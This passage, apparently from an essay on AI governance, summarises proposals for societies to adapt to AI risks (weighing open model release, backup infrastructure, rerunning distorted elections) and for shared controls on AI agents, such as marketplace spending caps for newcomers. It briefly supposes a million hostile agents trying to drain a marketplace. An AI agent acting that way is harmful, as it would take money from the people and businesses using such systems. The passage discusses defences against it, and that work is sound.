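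Bernardi and colleagues make a similar case for openness in AI. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder bioterrorists, but it would also hinder students and scientists working on diseases. Publishing a model's weights makes some harms harder to prevent, but it also spreads power and lets outsiders examine the model. Without other protections, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict their release. If society adapts, it can keep more of the benefits for the same risk.

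Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with road safety. Collisions involving pedestrians in Britain rose and later fell, and speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce deaths. People adapted to cars without banning them. For AI, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup systems and rapid repair plans for essential infrastructure and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election that AI-generated media had distorted. They propose using these measures alongside restrictions on dangerous models, because adaptation alone may not be enough.

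Some of the necessary protections have to be shared. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents working within one organisation, agents from several organisations working under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A company can impose a group limit on its own agents, and a marketplace can impose one on its members. No central authority can impose one on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues expect control to depend on public infrastructure and collective action. They identify who could act on each risk, but don't recommend particular policies.

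If payment networks and marketplaces agreed on such infrastructure, they could give strangers limited access instead of trusting them fully or shutting them out. A marketplace could let any new agent start trading immediately with an allowance of $10, and set a combined limit of $50,000 a day for all newcomers. Even if a million hostile agents arrived on the same morning, they could take no more than $50,000 that day, though honest newcomers might have to wait until the next day to make their first purchase.
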